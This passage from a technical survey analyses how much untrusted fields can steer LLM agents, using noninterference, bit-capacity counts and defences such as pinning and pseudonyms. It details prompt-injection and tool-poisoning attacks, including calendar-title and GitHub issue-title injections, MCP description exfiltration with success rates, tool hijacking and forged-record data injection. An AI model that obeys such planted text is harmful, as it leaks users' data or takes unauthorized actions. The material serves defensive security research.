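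The main theorem is that every program in the language that uses no endorsement satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, the condition in the table above. For integrity, this means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted results, except by preventing the program from finishing. The proof uses a modified run that replaces every computation on untrusted data with a dummy value. This run cannot depend on the attacker's input, and it produces each trusted result at least as often as the real program does, so it provides the third set of probabilities that the definition requires.

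Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs also cover the interpreter that runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation that could handle labels differently.

A second theorem covers programs that use endorsement. It guarantees that secrets do not reach public results, whatever the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. It gives no such guarantee for integrity, so an endorsed value can influence any action that its new label permits.

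The theorems also assume that developers label every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Values without a label count as trusted and public. If developers forget to label the attachment name, it enters the program as trusted and the theorems offer no protection against it. The model treats data sources as part of the program, although a real mail server or website is outside it.

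Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the payment details, as its plan required. Without endorsement, the software blocks this attack, but it also blocks legitimate payments of the same kind.

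### Label creep and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Labels become more restrictive as an agent works, which is called *label creep*. Once an untrusted result enters the context, everything the planner does afterwards counts as untrusted, even if the result had no effect on it. This can leave an agent unable to act. In FIDES's tests with GPT-4o, a simple agent that tracked labels but hid nothing completed 98.8% of banking tasks with policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Hiding untrusted values behind handles raised the completion rate with checks on to 52.5%.

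An agent can also limit label creep by starting again. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a rule that, before the agent first reads untrusted data, removes every tool an attacker might misuse. The rule restores those tools only in a new session. The LLMbda agent instead tests its program on artificial data that it can treat as trusted, so it can correct mistakes without error messages from real data making the next attempt untrusted.

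Careful labelling cannot help when the right action depends on the untrusted data itself. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if a stranger's email requests a meeting, and otherwise to reply that no meeting is needed. Let a be an email that requests a meeting and a′ one that doesn't. Noninterference requires the same trace for both, so the agent must get at least one of them wrong. Acting at random doesn't solve the problem, because each trace must be equally likely for both emails, which gives

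Pr(correct | a) + Pr(correct | a′) ≤ 1.

The agent can therefore be right at most half the time on average. The termination-insensitive version has the same limit, because the third set of probabilities must cover both correct outcomes and add up to at most 100%.

Noninterference allows tasks whose steps stay the same while the contents change, such as summarizing the latest three emails and sending the summary to a colleague. The FIDES paper sorts AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of steps could solve them whatever the data contained. No fixed sequence would work for 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and over 40% of the banking and chat tasks.

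CaMeL can handle some of these tasks because its programs may branch on untrusted data, but the planner has to foresee every branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures they examined came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

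Endorsement recovers some of the lost tasks by giving up noninterference at chosen points. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from their agent, it completed fewer banking tasks. The rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5, although the margins of error were about 20 points. In the calendar example, a developer could endorse a single yes-or-no answer about whether the email requests a meeting. The stranger could then decide whether the agent creates an event, but could not use that answer to make the agent do anything else.

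## Counting how much a field can carry

An agent that acts on anything an outsider wrote cannot satisfy full noninterference, so its developer needs a measure of the influence that remains. The simplest measure is the number of courses of action the outsider can choose between. If the planner learns only a yes or a no from an outsider's email, that number is at most two. Research on *quantitative information flow*, which measures how much information passes through a program, extends this count to many fields and steps.

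### From views to traces

Fix the trusted input t and the models' random numbers r, and suppose the planner gets its whole sanitized view at the start, as the mail agent does with its list. The observable trace then depends only on t, r and the view. Two attacker inputs that produce the same view must produce the same trace, so

number of traces the attacker can select ≤ number of views the attacker can produce.

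If the attacker can produce only one view, only one trace is possible, which is noninterference. The bound allows for a planner that reacts differently to every view, so we can state it without predicting the model's behaviour.

The *capacity* of a field is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values an attacker can make it take, in bits. A yes-or-no field has a capacity of 1 bit, a field with eight permitted values has 3 bits, and a field the attacker cannot change has none. If a view has n fields with ranges R₁ to Rₙ, the attacker can produce at most |R₁| × … × |Rₙ| views. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

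log₂(number of views) ≤ log₂|R₁| + … + log₂|Rₙ|.

The two sides are equal only if every combination of values can occur. If a list shows both a file name and the name's length, an attacker who chooses the name has also fixed the length, so adding a capacity for the length makes the total too high. That error is harmless in an upper limit. Forgetting a field is worse because it makes the total too low, and one forgotten free-text field can carry more than all the others combined.

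If r varies by chance from run to run, the same count limits how many probability distributions over traces the attacker can choose from. The agent may produce many more traces by chance, but the attacker doesn't select those.

### The mail agent before any narrowing

In the mail example, if names can use the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, including the space, each character carries log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits.

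| Field | Values a sender can choose from | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | up to 40 characters | 263 bits |
| Attachment name | up to 60 characters | 394 bits |
| Arrival time | 86,400 seconds | 16.4 bits |
| Body length | 10,000 lengths | 13.3 bits |
| One message | all four fields | 687 bits |
| Three messages | all twelve fields | 2,060 bits |

Allowing names shorter than the maximum adds less than 0.02 bits per name, because almost 99% of the possible names have the full length. If the mail tool has a fixed rule for ordering messages that arrive in the same second, the order of the list adds nothing, because the planner can already see the arrival times that determine it. The number of hostile messages also adds nothing, because it is always three. The total is slightly too high, by up to about 2.6 bits. Swapping the contents and times of the attacker's three messages leaves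 the list unchanged, so up to six combinations give the same view.

The two names account for 96% of the capacity. Hiding the arrival time and body length completely would still leave at least 657 bits per message. Real mail programs also accept accented letters, other scripts and emoji. With 150,000 characters to choose from, the display name alone could carry 688 bits.

Delivery delays make the arrival time harder to control, but they remove little of its capacity. If delivery takes between 0 and 10 seconds, a sender can choose sending times 11 seconds apart, so no two can produce the same arrival time. That leaves about 7,850 reliable choices, or 12.9 bits instead of 16.4.

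The agent's own options can set a lower limit than the fields do. If it can only go through the list in order and put each of the 20 messages into one of five folders, it has 5²⁰ possible traces, which limits the attacker's choice to at most 46.4 bits. An agent that also writes replies in its own words has no comparably small limit, because the text of the replies is part of the trace.

### Reads that depend on earlier answers

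Most agents read in several steps, choosing what to read next based on what they have found so far. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes a similar process, in which an attacker probes a cryptographic device for a secret, for example by timing it. Each measurement rules out some possible secrets and helps the attacker choose the next one to make. The model expresses the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret as a function of the number of measurements.

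An attack in this model is a tree in which each question leads to several possible answers, and each answer leads to another question. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021), a set of course slides based on the model, gives a small example. The secret is a number from 1 to 4, and the attacker can ask whether it is 1, whether it is at most 2, or whether it is 4. The attacker can identify any secret in two steps by first asking whether it is at most 2, then choosing the next question based on the answer. Any two questions chosen in advance would leave two of the numbers indistinguishable.

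With an agent, the planner asks the questions, and the unknown is which text the attacker wrote. For fixed t and r, texts that lead to the same sequence of answers produce the same trace. If the planner asks n questions with at most k possible answers each, there are at most kⁿ answer sequences, so the total capacity is at most n × log₂ k bits.

The questions can also have different numbers of possible answers. Suppose the planner asks whether an email contains an invoice. If it does, the planner asks which of four suppliers sent it, and if it doesn't, whether it needs a reply. That makes 4 + 2 = 6 possible sequences of answers. The longer path uses 1 + 2 = 3 bits, which gives an upper bound of 2³ = 8 sequences, slightly above the actual count.

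In general, if no path uses more than B bits, there are at most 2ᴮ sequences. The proof gives the start of the tree weight 1 and divides the weight equally among the possible answers at every question. A path that uses b bits ends with weight 1/2ᵇ, which is at least 1/2ᴮ. These final weights add up to 1, so there are at most 2ᴮ paths. *Trident* counts sequences this way in its theorem on bounded influence.

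This argument doesn't require predicting which questions the planner will choose. Finding the most revealing sequence of questions exactly would take a great deal of computation. According to Bultan, the work grows as a power of the number of possible questions, and the exponent grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Köpf and Basin also developed approximations.

The argument still holds if the attacker reacts to the agent, for example by changing a web page between two visits, because the count covers sequences of answers regardless of when the attacker chose them. For the argument to hold, the count must include everything the attacker can vary, even whether an answer arrives.

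Adding up the steps overstates the total if the agent reads the same thing twice. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider (2010) describe a program that holds a fixed number supplied by an attacker and shows the user any bits they request. A user who asks for the last bit and then for the last two bits learns two bits, not three. An agent that opens the same stored email five times gets nothing new after the first complete reading. A live web page can change between visits, so each visit counts in full.

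*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses a similar sum for information that leaks out of a language model. Over N queries, an attacker learns at most N times what the most revealing single query could give away, even if each query depends on earlier replies. In the paper's experiments on seven models, attacks needed about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answers and a few dozen when the attacker could see the model's full reasoning.

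Such leaks can help an attacker influence an agent, because each visible reaction gives a clue about which field values work. The counting bound applies even to an attacker who already knows which view leads to which trace, so hiding the agent's reactions can slow an attacker down without lowering the bound.

### Undue influence and contamination

Newsome, McCamant and Song applied this kind of count to integrity in 2009. Clarkson and Schneider describe the method as analysing a running program and measuring an attacker's influence as the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker can cause.

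The amount of influence can help separate *undue influence* from ordinary influence. Nearly every useful program reacts to input from strangers, so influence alone is a poor sign of an attack. If a stranger's input selects one of four menu functions, the stranger has 2 bits of influence over what the program does next, as the programmer intended. If the input can set the address of the next instruction to any 32-bit number, the stranger has 32 bits of influence and can probably take over the program. Similarly, if an agent files an email into one of five folders based on its contents, the email has 2.3 bits of influence over the next tool call. An email that determines the full text of a shell command may have hundreds.

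Clarkson and Schneider use the term *contamination* for how much a user who sees only a program's trusted inputs and outputs can work out about the untrusted inputs. Its average is

C = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" turns this into a measure of leakage. In one of their examples, a program compares a trusted bit with an untrusted one and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A user who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one from the output, so the contamination is 1 bit.

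They also describe *suppression*, the loss of information that the output should have contained. Suppose a program should repeat a trusted value. If it adds the attacker's value alongside, the output is contaminated but nothing is missing. If it scrambles the trusted value using the attacker's, the user may be unable to recover the trusted value, so the program has also suppressed information. In the mail example, the hostile messages could cause suppression by making the agent overlook an urgent message from the user's employer. The counting bound includes the trace where this happens among the possible ones, but you can't tell from the number of bits that information is missing.

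According to Clarkson and Schneider, contamination in a single run equals the measure of Newsome, McCamant and Song if the program is deterministic and the attacker controls every input that isn't constant. Strictly, the two figures match only if every output is also equally likely. Suppose an attacker can make a message look urgent or routine and chooses "urgent" 99% of the time. Counting the two possible outputs gives 1 bit, but the average contamination is only 0.08 bits, because an output that is almost always the same reveals little about the input. A defender shouldn't rely on the lower figure, since the attacker can change how often they choose each option at any time.

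### Averages and worst cases

Contamination is based on Shannon's measure of information, which averages over all possible outcomes. *Min-entropy* depends only on the probability of the most likely value, which is the chance of guessing a secret correctly on the first attempt. A secret with many possible values can have high Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess if one value is much more likely than the rest.

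For integrity, the corresponding concern is an attacker who wants one particular outcome. The min-entropy version of capacity takes the attacker's best chance of causing each outcome, adds these chances up and takes the logarithm:

log₂ Σ (highest probability of the outcome under any attacker input).

Two hypothetical filters, each given an 80-bit field, show why the choice of measure matters. Filter A passes the field on unchanged in one run out of eight and otherwise replaces it with a fixed notice. Filter B always reduces the field to one of 1,024 codes.

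| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon capacity | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Min-entropy capacity | 77 bits | 10 bits |
| Distinct attacker values that can reach the planner | 2⁸⁰, each with a chance of one in eight | 1,024, each with certainty |

The filters are equal by Shannon's measure because they can carry the same amount of information over many uses. That long-run total doesn't matter to an attacker who needs to get one exact file name past filter A, which will let it through in one of every eight emails on average. Min-entropy is the better measure against an attacker who can choose the input and needs to succeed only once. It never gives a lower capacity than Shannon's measure, and for a deterministic system both equal the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

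The counting bound also limits the min-entropy capacity when the agent behaves randomly. Under any single view, the probabilities of all outcomes add up to at most 1. With M views, the attacker's best chances of causing each outcome therefore add up to at most M, so their average over N outcomes is at most M/N. For example, if an attacker can produce eight views and the agent can send a file to any of 1,000 recipients, the attacker's best chance of getting it to a given recipient is at most 0.8% on average. The attacker might still be able to get it to any one of eight particular recipients every time.

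Some measurements of influence describe one prompt rather than the worst case. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each part of a prompt affects a model's output by considering small changes to the numbers that represent that part inside the model. In its example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The estimated flow into the agent's recommendation was 82 bits from the planted instruction, 27 from the developer's system prompt and 16 from the rest of the context.

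They proved, under certain assumptions about the model, that their method doesn't underestimate the effect of sufficiently small changes to the prompt. But an attacker can replace the whole passage, so the 82 bits do not limit what someone could achieve through a CV. The estimate is better suited to finding which part of a prompt led to a suspicious action.

### Bits per second and short messages

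US government guidance on covert channels set its thresholds as rates. The National Computer Security Center's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in 1983 and became a Department of Defense standard in 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes any channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary device displayed it.

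The guideline accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because narrowing them further could be costly and slow the system for legitimate users. It also recommends letting administrators audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit per 10 seconds. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, published in 1993, makes recommendations that go beyond the standard.

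These rates make sense if the danger is a spy copying large files, because a one-megabyte file takes about three months at 1 bit per second. They are much less useful for the mail agent. Its attacker has 2,060 bits spread over one day. That averages 0.024 bits per second, which is below even the threshold for auditing, but each attachment name still has room for a short instruction.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, raised this objection to rates in general. They use "capacity" for the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information in the long run, whereas the capacity of a field in an agent's context is a total. In their example, a channel takes one tick of a clock to send the first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

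lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n → ∞.

The channel has zero capacity in their sense, but it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, although it carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. They therefore proposed a *small message criterion*, which also considers how long a message must be, and how accurately it must arrive, to do damage.

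They also objected to the Orange Book's use of "bandwidth" for these rates. In communication theory, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal uses, and capacity depends on both bandwidth and noise.

Moskowitz and Kang doubted that practical systems could remove every covert channel, partly because reliable software needs acknowledgements. In their payroll example, a program with access to secret pay records acknowledges a request. If it can control when it sends the acknowledgement, it can leak a secret through the delay. Removing the acknowledgement closes the channel, but the requesting program then can't detect whether its message arrived and might reset an employee's weekly hours before the payroll program has read them.

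For an agent, the total number of bits a field can carry over a run is more informative than the rate, because a short message may be enough. If the attacker can try again every day, the total over all attempts matters too. A limit of 3 bits per run allows up to 90 bits over 30 runs.

### Choices and harm

A field's capacity in bits measures how many options an attacker has, not how much harm they can do. An attacker who can select one of 1,024 polite greetings for a reply has 10 bits of influence but can do far less damage than one whose single bit decides whether the agent pays an invoice. Reducing a field from 10 bits to 1 lowers the worst possible loss only if it removes the worst outcome from the attacker's options.

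A low count makes it easier to find out which traces the attacker could select. If the attacker can produce only eight views and the random numbers are fixed, a tester can run the agent on all eight and inspect every resulting trace. If the random numbers vary, the tester needs repeated runs for each view and may still miss rare traces. In the mail example, with its 2,060 bits, even a million tests would cover almost none of the possible views.

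## Closing the channel in names and descriptions

Display names and attachment names make up 96% of the capacity in the mail example, so they are the first fields to narrow. Narrowing them is awkward because an agent needs names to act. Tool names and descriptions pose another problem because they usually reach the model alongside the developer's instructions.

### Why a fence suits names badly

Fencing text off as data is reasonable for a message body, which the planner can summarize or ignore. But to move a file, check out a branch, or delete a calendar event by its title, the planner has to copy the name exactly into a tool call. The name then also appears outside the fence, in text the model wrote, and usually stays in the context for later steps.

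Filtering has a similar problem. If software deletes suspicious words from a file name, the tool can no longer find the file. Restricting characters doesn't help much either. Git, the most common system for managing code, forbids spaces in branch names, but a contributor can still write a whole sentence by joining the words with hyphens.

### Attacks carried by titles

Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that the title of a calendar invitation could take control of Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sends the invitation, and the assistant reads the title when the user asks about the week's events. In one demonstration, the title contained instructions to wait until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks" and then open the windows of the user's home. Email subjects and shared document titles also worked. The researchers reported 14 attacks to Google in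 February 2025. Google responded with more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of links and a classifier for malicious instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but a title that passes the classifier still reaches the model in full.

A real compromise of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, may have begun with an issue title in 2026. Cline had added an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post in its GitHub repository. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), describes how the software pasted each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. On a copy of the repository, Khan tested a title written to look like an error message. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package named in the title in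 every attempt. An attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's release process reused and steal the credentials for publishing updates.

Khan reported the problem on January 1 and published it on February 9, after trying several times to reach Cline. Cline removed the agent that day but deleted the wrong publishing credential. On February 17, someone used the one it should have deleted to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed another program, OpenClaw. Cline published a replacement about eight hours later. Khan thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it, and the AI Incident Database also describes the prompt injection only as reported. Masking issue bodies would not have closed this route, because the title alone was enough in Khan's tests.

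### Tool names, parameters and descriptions

A tool's definition contains its name, a description and a list of parameters, which can have their own descriptions and default values. In Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security blogger had a model print the part of its system prompt that defines tools, and it included the titles, descriptions and parameter names supplied by an MCP server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that this text enters the context when the client connects, so a server can influence the model even if the agent never calls its tools.

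The planner needs tool names and descriptions to choose a tool but, as *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains, cannot check that they are true. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that client programs enforced no policy on this text. Models rarely object to malicious instructions in a description, perhaps because descriptions normally tell the agent when to call a tool, so an order there seems less out of place than one in a web page. In *MCPTox* (2025), a test of poisoned definitions on 45 real servers, even the model that refused most often did so less than 3% of the time.

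Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, compared four places in a tool definition where an attacker can write. Their attacker runs one of the servers connected to the agent and wants it to make an extra call after finishing the user's task. That call sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's reply. They gave GPT-4o 160 GitHub tasks and put a short reference to the attacker's logging tool in one place at a time:

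- The description caused the extra call most often.
- The tool name caused it less often than the description.
- The parameter name also caused it less often than the description.
- The default value of a parameter did too.

The ranking understates what descriptions can do, because the test used the same kind of short directive in every field. In a separate test, the best bare directive in the description succeeded 12.4% of the time. Saying when to make the call, giving a reason and insisting that it was compulsory raised this to 66.8%. A description has room for these additions, whereas the other three fields have to look like code.

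With the full text in the description, the attack succeeded in 63% to 100% of runs across 18 combinations of model and server. In 16 of them, the agent's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user would often see a normal result. The main tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken. Filtering the descriptions did not work well. One detector flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also 136 of 159 honest ones, and another missed all 100 malicious ones.

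Even short fields can be harmful. HiddenLayer's *exploiting mcp tool parameters* reports that well-chosen parameter names were enough to extract sensitive data, including the full system prompt. A default value can also be harmful, even if it doesn't resemble an instruction. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a tool whose default settings include a dangerous combination of options, which an agent adopts by accepting the defaults.

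In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) varied the fields of a tool in WebMCP, a protocol that lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. A malicious script on the page added the tool, which sent data to the attacker. Agents never used it when it was named "diagnostic_probe" and had a neutral description. The researchers then renamed it "audit_logger", which sounds like part of an office procedure, and changed other fields.

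| What the attacker changed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with the neutral name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Name and read-only hint | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Name and parameter descriptions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

The read-only hint is a true-or-false value that marks a tool as making no changes. The 87% result came from a test that also changed the tool's name, and the table has no row for the new name alone, so the hint's separate effect is unknown. In a broader test with a different name and four kinds of task, a tool with the hint succeeded only 6% of the time. Another test, which used a plausible business name, averaged 39%. The paper describes that test once as changing only the name and once as adding a warning to the description, so the effect of a name alone is also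 unclear. Results differ enough between models and settings that a developer should not leave a field open because it had little effect in one test.

### Tools that hijack other tools

A description can also change how the agent uses somebody else's tool. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) gives the example of a YouTube search tool that expects its input as a comma-separated list. The attacker supplies a second tool described as preparing such lists. An agent searching YouTube calls the attacker's tool first, which lets the attacker record or replace the search terms. Other malicious tools were described as checking a real tool's results.

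The researchers built a program that writes a malicious companion for a given tool and then tests it in an agent. They ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building agents. For each tool, they tested one companion designed to run before it and another designed to run after, in five rounds each.

| Result | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Agent called the companion before or after the target | 50 |
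| Companion also collected data related to the target | 48 |
| Companion also corrupted the target's input or output | 45 |

A tool counted as affected if any of the five rounds succeeded in either position, so these figures are not success rates. On the LangChain tools, agents using GPT-4o called the companion in 75% of attempts when it was meant to run first and 42% when it was meant to run second. The rates for Llama-4-Scout were 26% and 14%. Much of that difference came from invalid tool calls by Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model, and those are not evidence that it resists the attack.

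Marking tool results as untrusted made little difference. In a test on ten targets, hijacking fell from 78% to 60% for companions that run first but rose from 73% to 79% for those that run second. This is unsurprising, because the marking covered what tools returned, while the attack was in their descriptions. The attacker may not need to claim a connection with another tool. When a malicious search tool was advertised as responding fast, an agent based on Qwen2.5 chose it over Google Search for all 30 queries.

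### Indices and types

The safest way to close these channels is to keep the attacker's wording away from the planner. Each way of doing this also removes something the planner might have used, and most of the drawbacks below are inferred from what it can no longer do.

The software can replace the sender's name with an index into a list the user already trusts. Suppose the user of the mail agent has 50 contacts. The software compares the authenticated address with the list and gives the planner either one of the 50 contacts or the word "unknown". This leaves 51 possible values, or log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 bits instead of 263. The planner can still see a readable name if the software takes it from the user's address book.

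The figure of 5.67 bits assumes an attacker who can send mail from all 50 accounts. An attacker who controls none of them always appears as "unknown" and can convey 0 bits. Someone who has broken into one contact's account can appear as that contact or as "unknown", which is 1 bit per message. These lower figures depend on the address check, because without it, a forged sender field could pass for a contact. They also require that strangers can't add themselves to the list, as they could, for instance, if the mail program saved everyone the user replies to.

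This measure disadvantages legitimate strangers. A new client and a spammer both appear as "unknown", so the agent cannot use the sender's name to prioritize the client.

Attachment names can't be checked against a trusted list, because anyone can invent a new name. The software can instead map each name to a small set of types, such as PDF, text document, spreadsheet, presentation, image, archive, calendar file and other. With eight types, the field carries at most 3 bits. A sender can lie about the type if the software looks only at the file extension. Inspecting the file makes lying harder but doesn't lower the capacity, because the sender can attach a real file of any type. The types could also describe the subject, such as "invoice" or "contract". A quarantined model would then have to read the name, but the limit stays at 3 bits as long as the software accepts only one of eight permitted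 answers.

| Capacity of the name fields | Original names | Attacker can use any contact's account | Attacker is always "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 263 bits | 5.67 bits | 0 bits |
| Attachment | 394 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Both, in one message | 657 bits | 8.67 bits | 3 bits |
| Both, in three messages | 1,971 bits | 26.0 bits | 9 bits |

Nine bits allow 512 combinations of attachment types, few enough to test one by one if nothing else varies, and none of them can spell out an instruction. But arrival time and body length still add 29.7 bits per message. The planner also can't tell two PDFs apart by name, which is a problem if the user wants only one of them.

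### Pseudonyms and handles

Fresh pseudonyms let the planner tell items apart without seeing their names. The software labels the attachments "file 1", "file 2" and so on, and privately records the real name behind each label. If it assigns the labels at random in each run, they carry nothing that the attacker chose. Numbering the files alphabetically would reopen the channel, because a sender could move a file up the list by starting its name with "A".

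Repeated names can also carry information. If two files with the same name get the same label, an attacker with three messages can make all three names match, make any one pair match or make them all different. Those five patterns carry 2.3 bits. An attacker who also knows the names of the other 17 attachments, all different, can copy them. Each hostile name then either matches one of the 17 or is new, and new names can match each other, which gives

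17³ + 3 × 17² + 3 × 17 × 2 + 5 = 5,887 patterns,

or 12.5 bits. Giving every attachment its own label removes this channel, but the planner then can't recognize that two messages carry files with the same name.

Pseudonyms fail when the user refers to an item by its real name. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward "budget.xlsx" to an accountant. The planner sees only the labels "file 1" to "file 20", so it can't identify the right file. The software could replace the name in the user's request with the right label before passing the request to the planner. This works for exact names, but not for a request such as "forward the budget Anna sent".

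Replacing names in the request also gives the attacker a new way to interfere. If the attacker sends another file called "budget.xlsx", the name matches two labels. If the attacker calls a file "forward", poorly written software might replace that verb in the user's request with a file label. The attacker would then have altered the trusted instructions without the planner seeing the name. Replacing only names that the user puts in quotation marks would prevent most such mistaken replacements.

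The user could also pick the file from a list on the screen, but this would interrupt them, and they might choose a lookalike. For vaguer requests, a quarantined model could compare the user's words with the real names and return one of the 20 labels or "none". Each lookup carries at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. This limits how many files the attacker can steer the agent towards, but the agent may still send the accountant the wrong one.

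The mail tool needs a file's real name to act on it, so the planner can refer to the file by its label and the controller can fill in the stored name. With this approach, the planner can't correct a misspelled name or choose a folder based on the name.

The stored name can still cause harm after the controller fills it in. If a tool builds a shell command from it, symbols in the name could run as part of the command, so the tool has to pass the name as data. Many tools also repeat the name when they confirm an action. Unless the software replaces the name in that reply too, the attacker's text reaches the planner one step later.

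### Pinning tool descriptions

A tool description needs different treatment because the planner has to read it. A developer can review the description once and then *pin* it. The software hashes the tool's name, description, parameters and default values into a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any of them does. At each later connection, it recomputes the hash and withholds the tool if the result differs. The server's operator can then choose only between the approved text and no tool, which is 1 bit per tool, or up to 10 bits for a server with ten tools.

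The drawback is that every update requires a new review, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake. Developers with many of these reviews may start approving changes without reading them.

The hash must cover the text that the model receives. Li and colleagues found that some toolkits fetch tool names and descriptions from a remote server when they start, so pinning the downloaded code would miss a later change to that text. Pinning also preserves anything the reviewer overlooked. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* describes invisible characters that the model reads but the person approving the description can't see. The hash of such a description stays valid with the hidden text in place, so the software should reject these characters before the review.

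Visible text can be hard to judge too, because legitimate tools also use phrases such as "always use this". A developer can write their own descriptions for approved tools instead of relying on the server's wording, but this takes more work and can leave the agent with outdated instructions when a tool changes.

Pinning a description does not stop another tool from taking the same name. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a malicious script succeeded in every run when it registered a legitimate tool's name first. Tying each name to its origin, the source that registered it, reduced the success rate to zero. Their rule rejects a later registration from a different origin, which would favour an attacker who registers first, so the software needs to know the right origin in advance.

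They countered misleading descriptions by restricting what data an outside tool could receive. Attack success again fell to zero, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, so the defence prevented the leak but did not reduce the description's influence on the planner.

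## Closing the channel in formatting and delimiters

A field can mislead a planner without containing an instruction. Tools usually return structured text in which *delimiters*, such as quotation marks, brackets and line breaks, mark where one field ends and the next begins. If an email's body contains text that looks like the start of another email, the planner may believe it has received two emails, the second from a sender the attacker chose. Choi and colleagues named this attack *agent data injection* in July 2026. Masking the bodies, as in the mail example, doesn't prevent it, because a 60-character attachment name is long enough to imitate the end of its own field and add a false sender.

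### Parsers and models

Let I be the agent's instructions, D_T the trusted data in its context and D_U the untrusted data. The attacker adds D_A to the untrusted data. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, where ‖ means that one text sits inside another, the attack succeeds if

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

The model then responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data, whereas in an ordinary prompt injection it responds as if that text were part of I. After a data injection, the agent is still doing what the user asked, but with false information, so a filter that looks for commands finds none.

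Older software has a similar problem with a reliable solution. A *parser* is a program that splits structured text into fields by exact rules. To attack a database through a web form, for example, an intruder has to type the exact quotation mark that the parser treats as the end of a value. The usual defence is *escaping*, which puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside a value so that the parser treats the mark as ordinary text.

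A language model infers structure from everything it reads rather than consistently applying escaping rules, so it can still treat an escaped quotation mark as the end of a field. Tests with GPT-5.2 used JSON, which puts quotation marks around names and values and curly brackets around each record. Forged records with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time. Curly quotation marks, which no JSON parser accepts as delimiters, worked about as well, at 43.3%, and dollar signs succeeded 38.8% of the time. The overall shape of the forgery mattered more than the exact characters. Across six models, loose fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of attempts, well below the rate for complete fake records.

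### A forged button, a forged author and a forged tool result

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial and open-source agents in three ways, one of which targets agents that browse the web. These agents receive a simplified list of the page's buttons, links and text, each with a number, and click a button by giving its number. The attacker posts a product review that imitates another entry in the list, a "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When an agent summarizing the reviews tries to click "Read More", the software looks up the number and clicks "Buy Now" instead, buying the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which all numbered the elements in order, making the numbers easy to predict.

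Another attack fakes a comment's authorship. A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer suggested in a GitHub issue. The attacker's comment contains text that looks like a separate comment from a maintainer recommending a certain command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable, even though the user had told the agent whose advice to follow.

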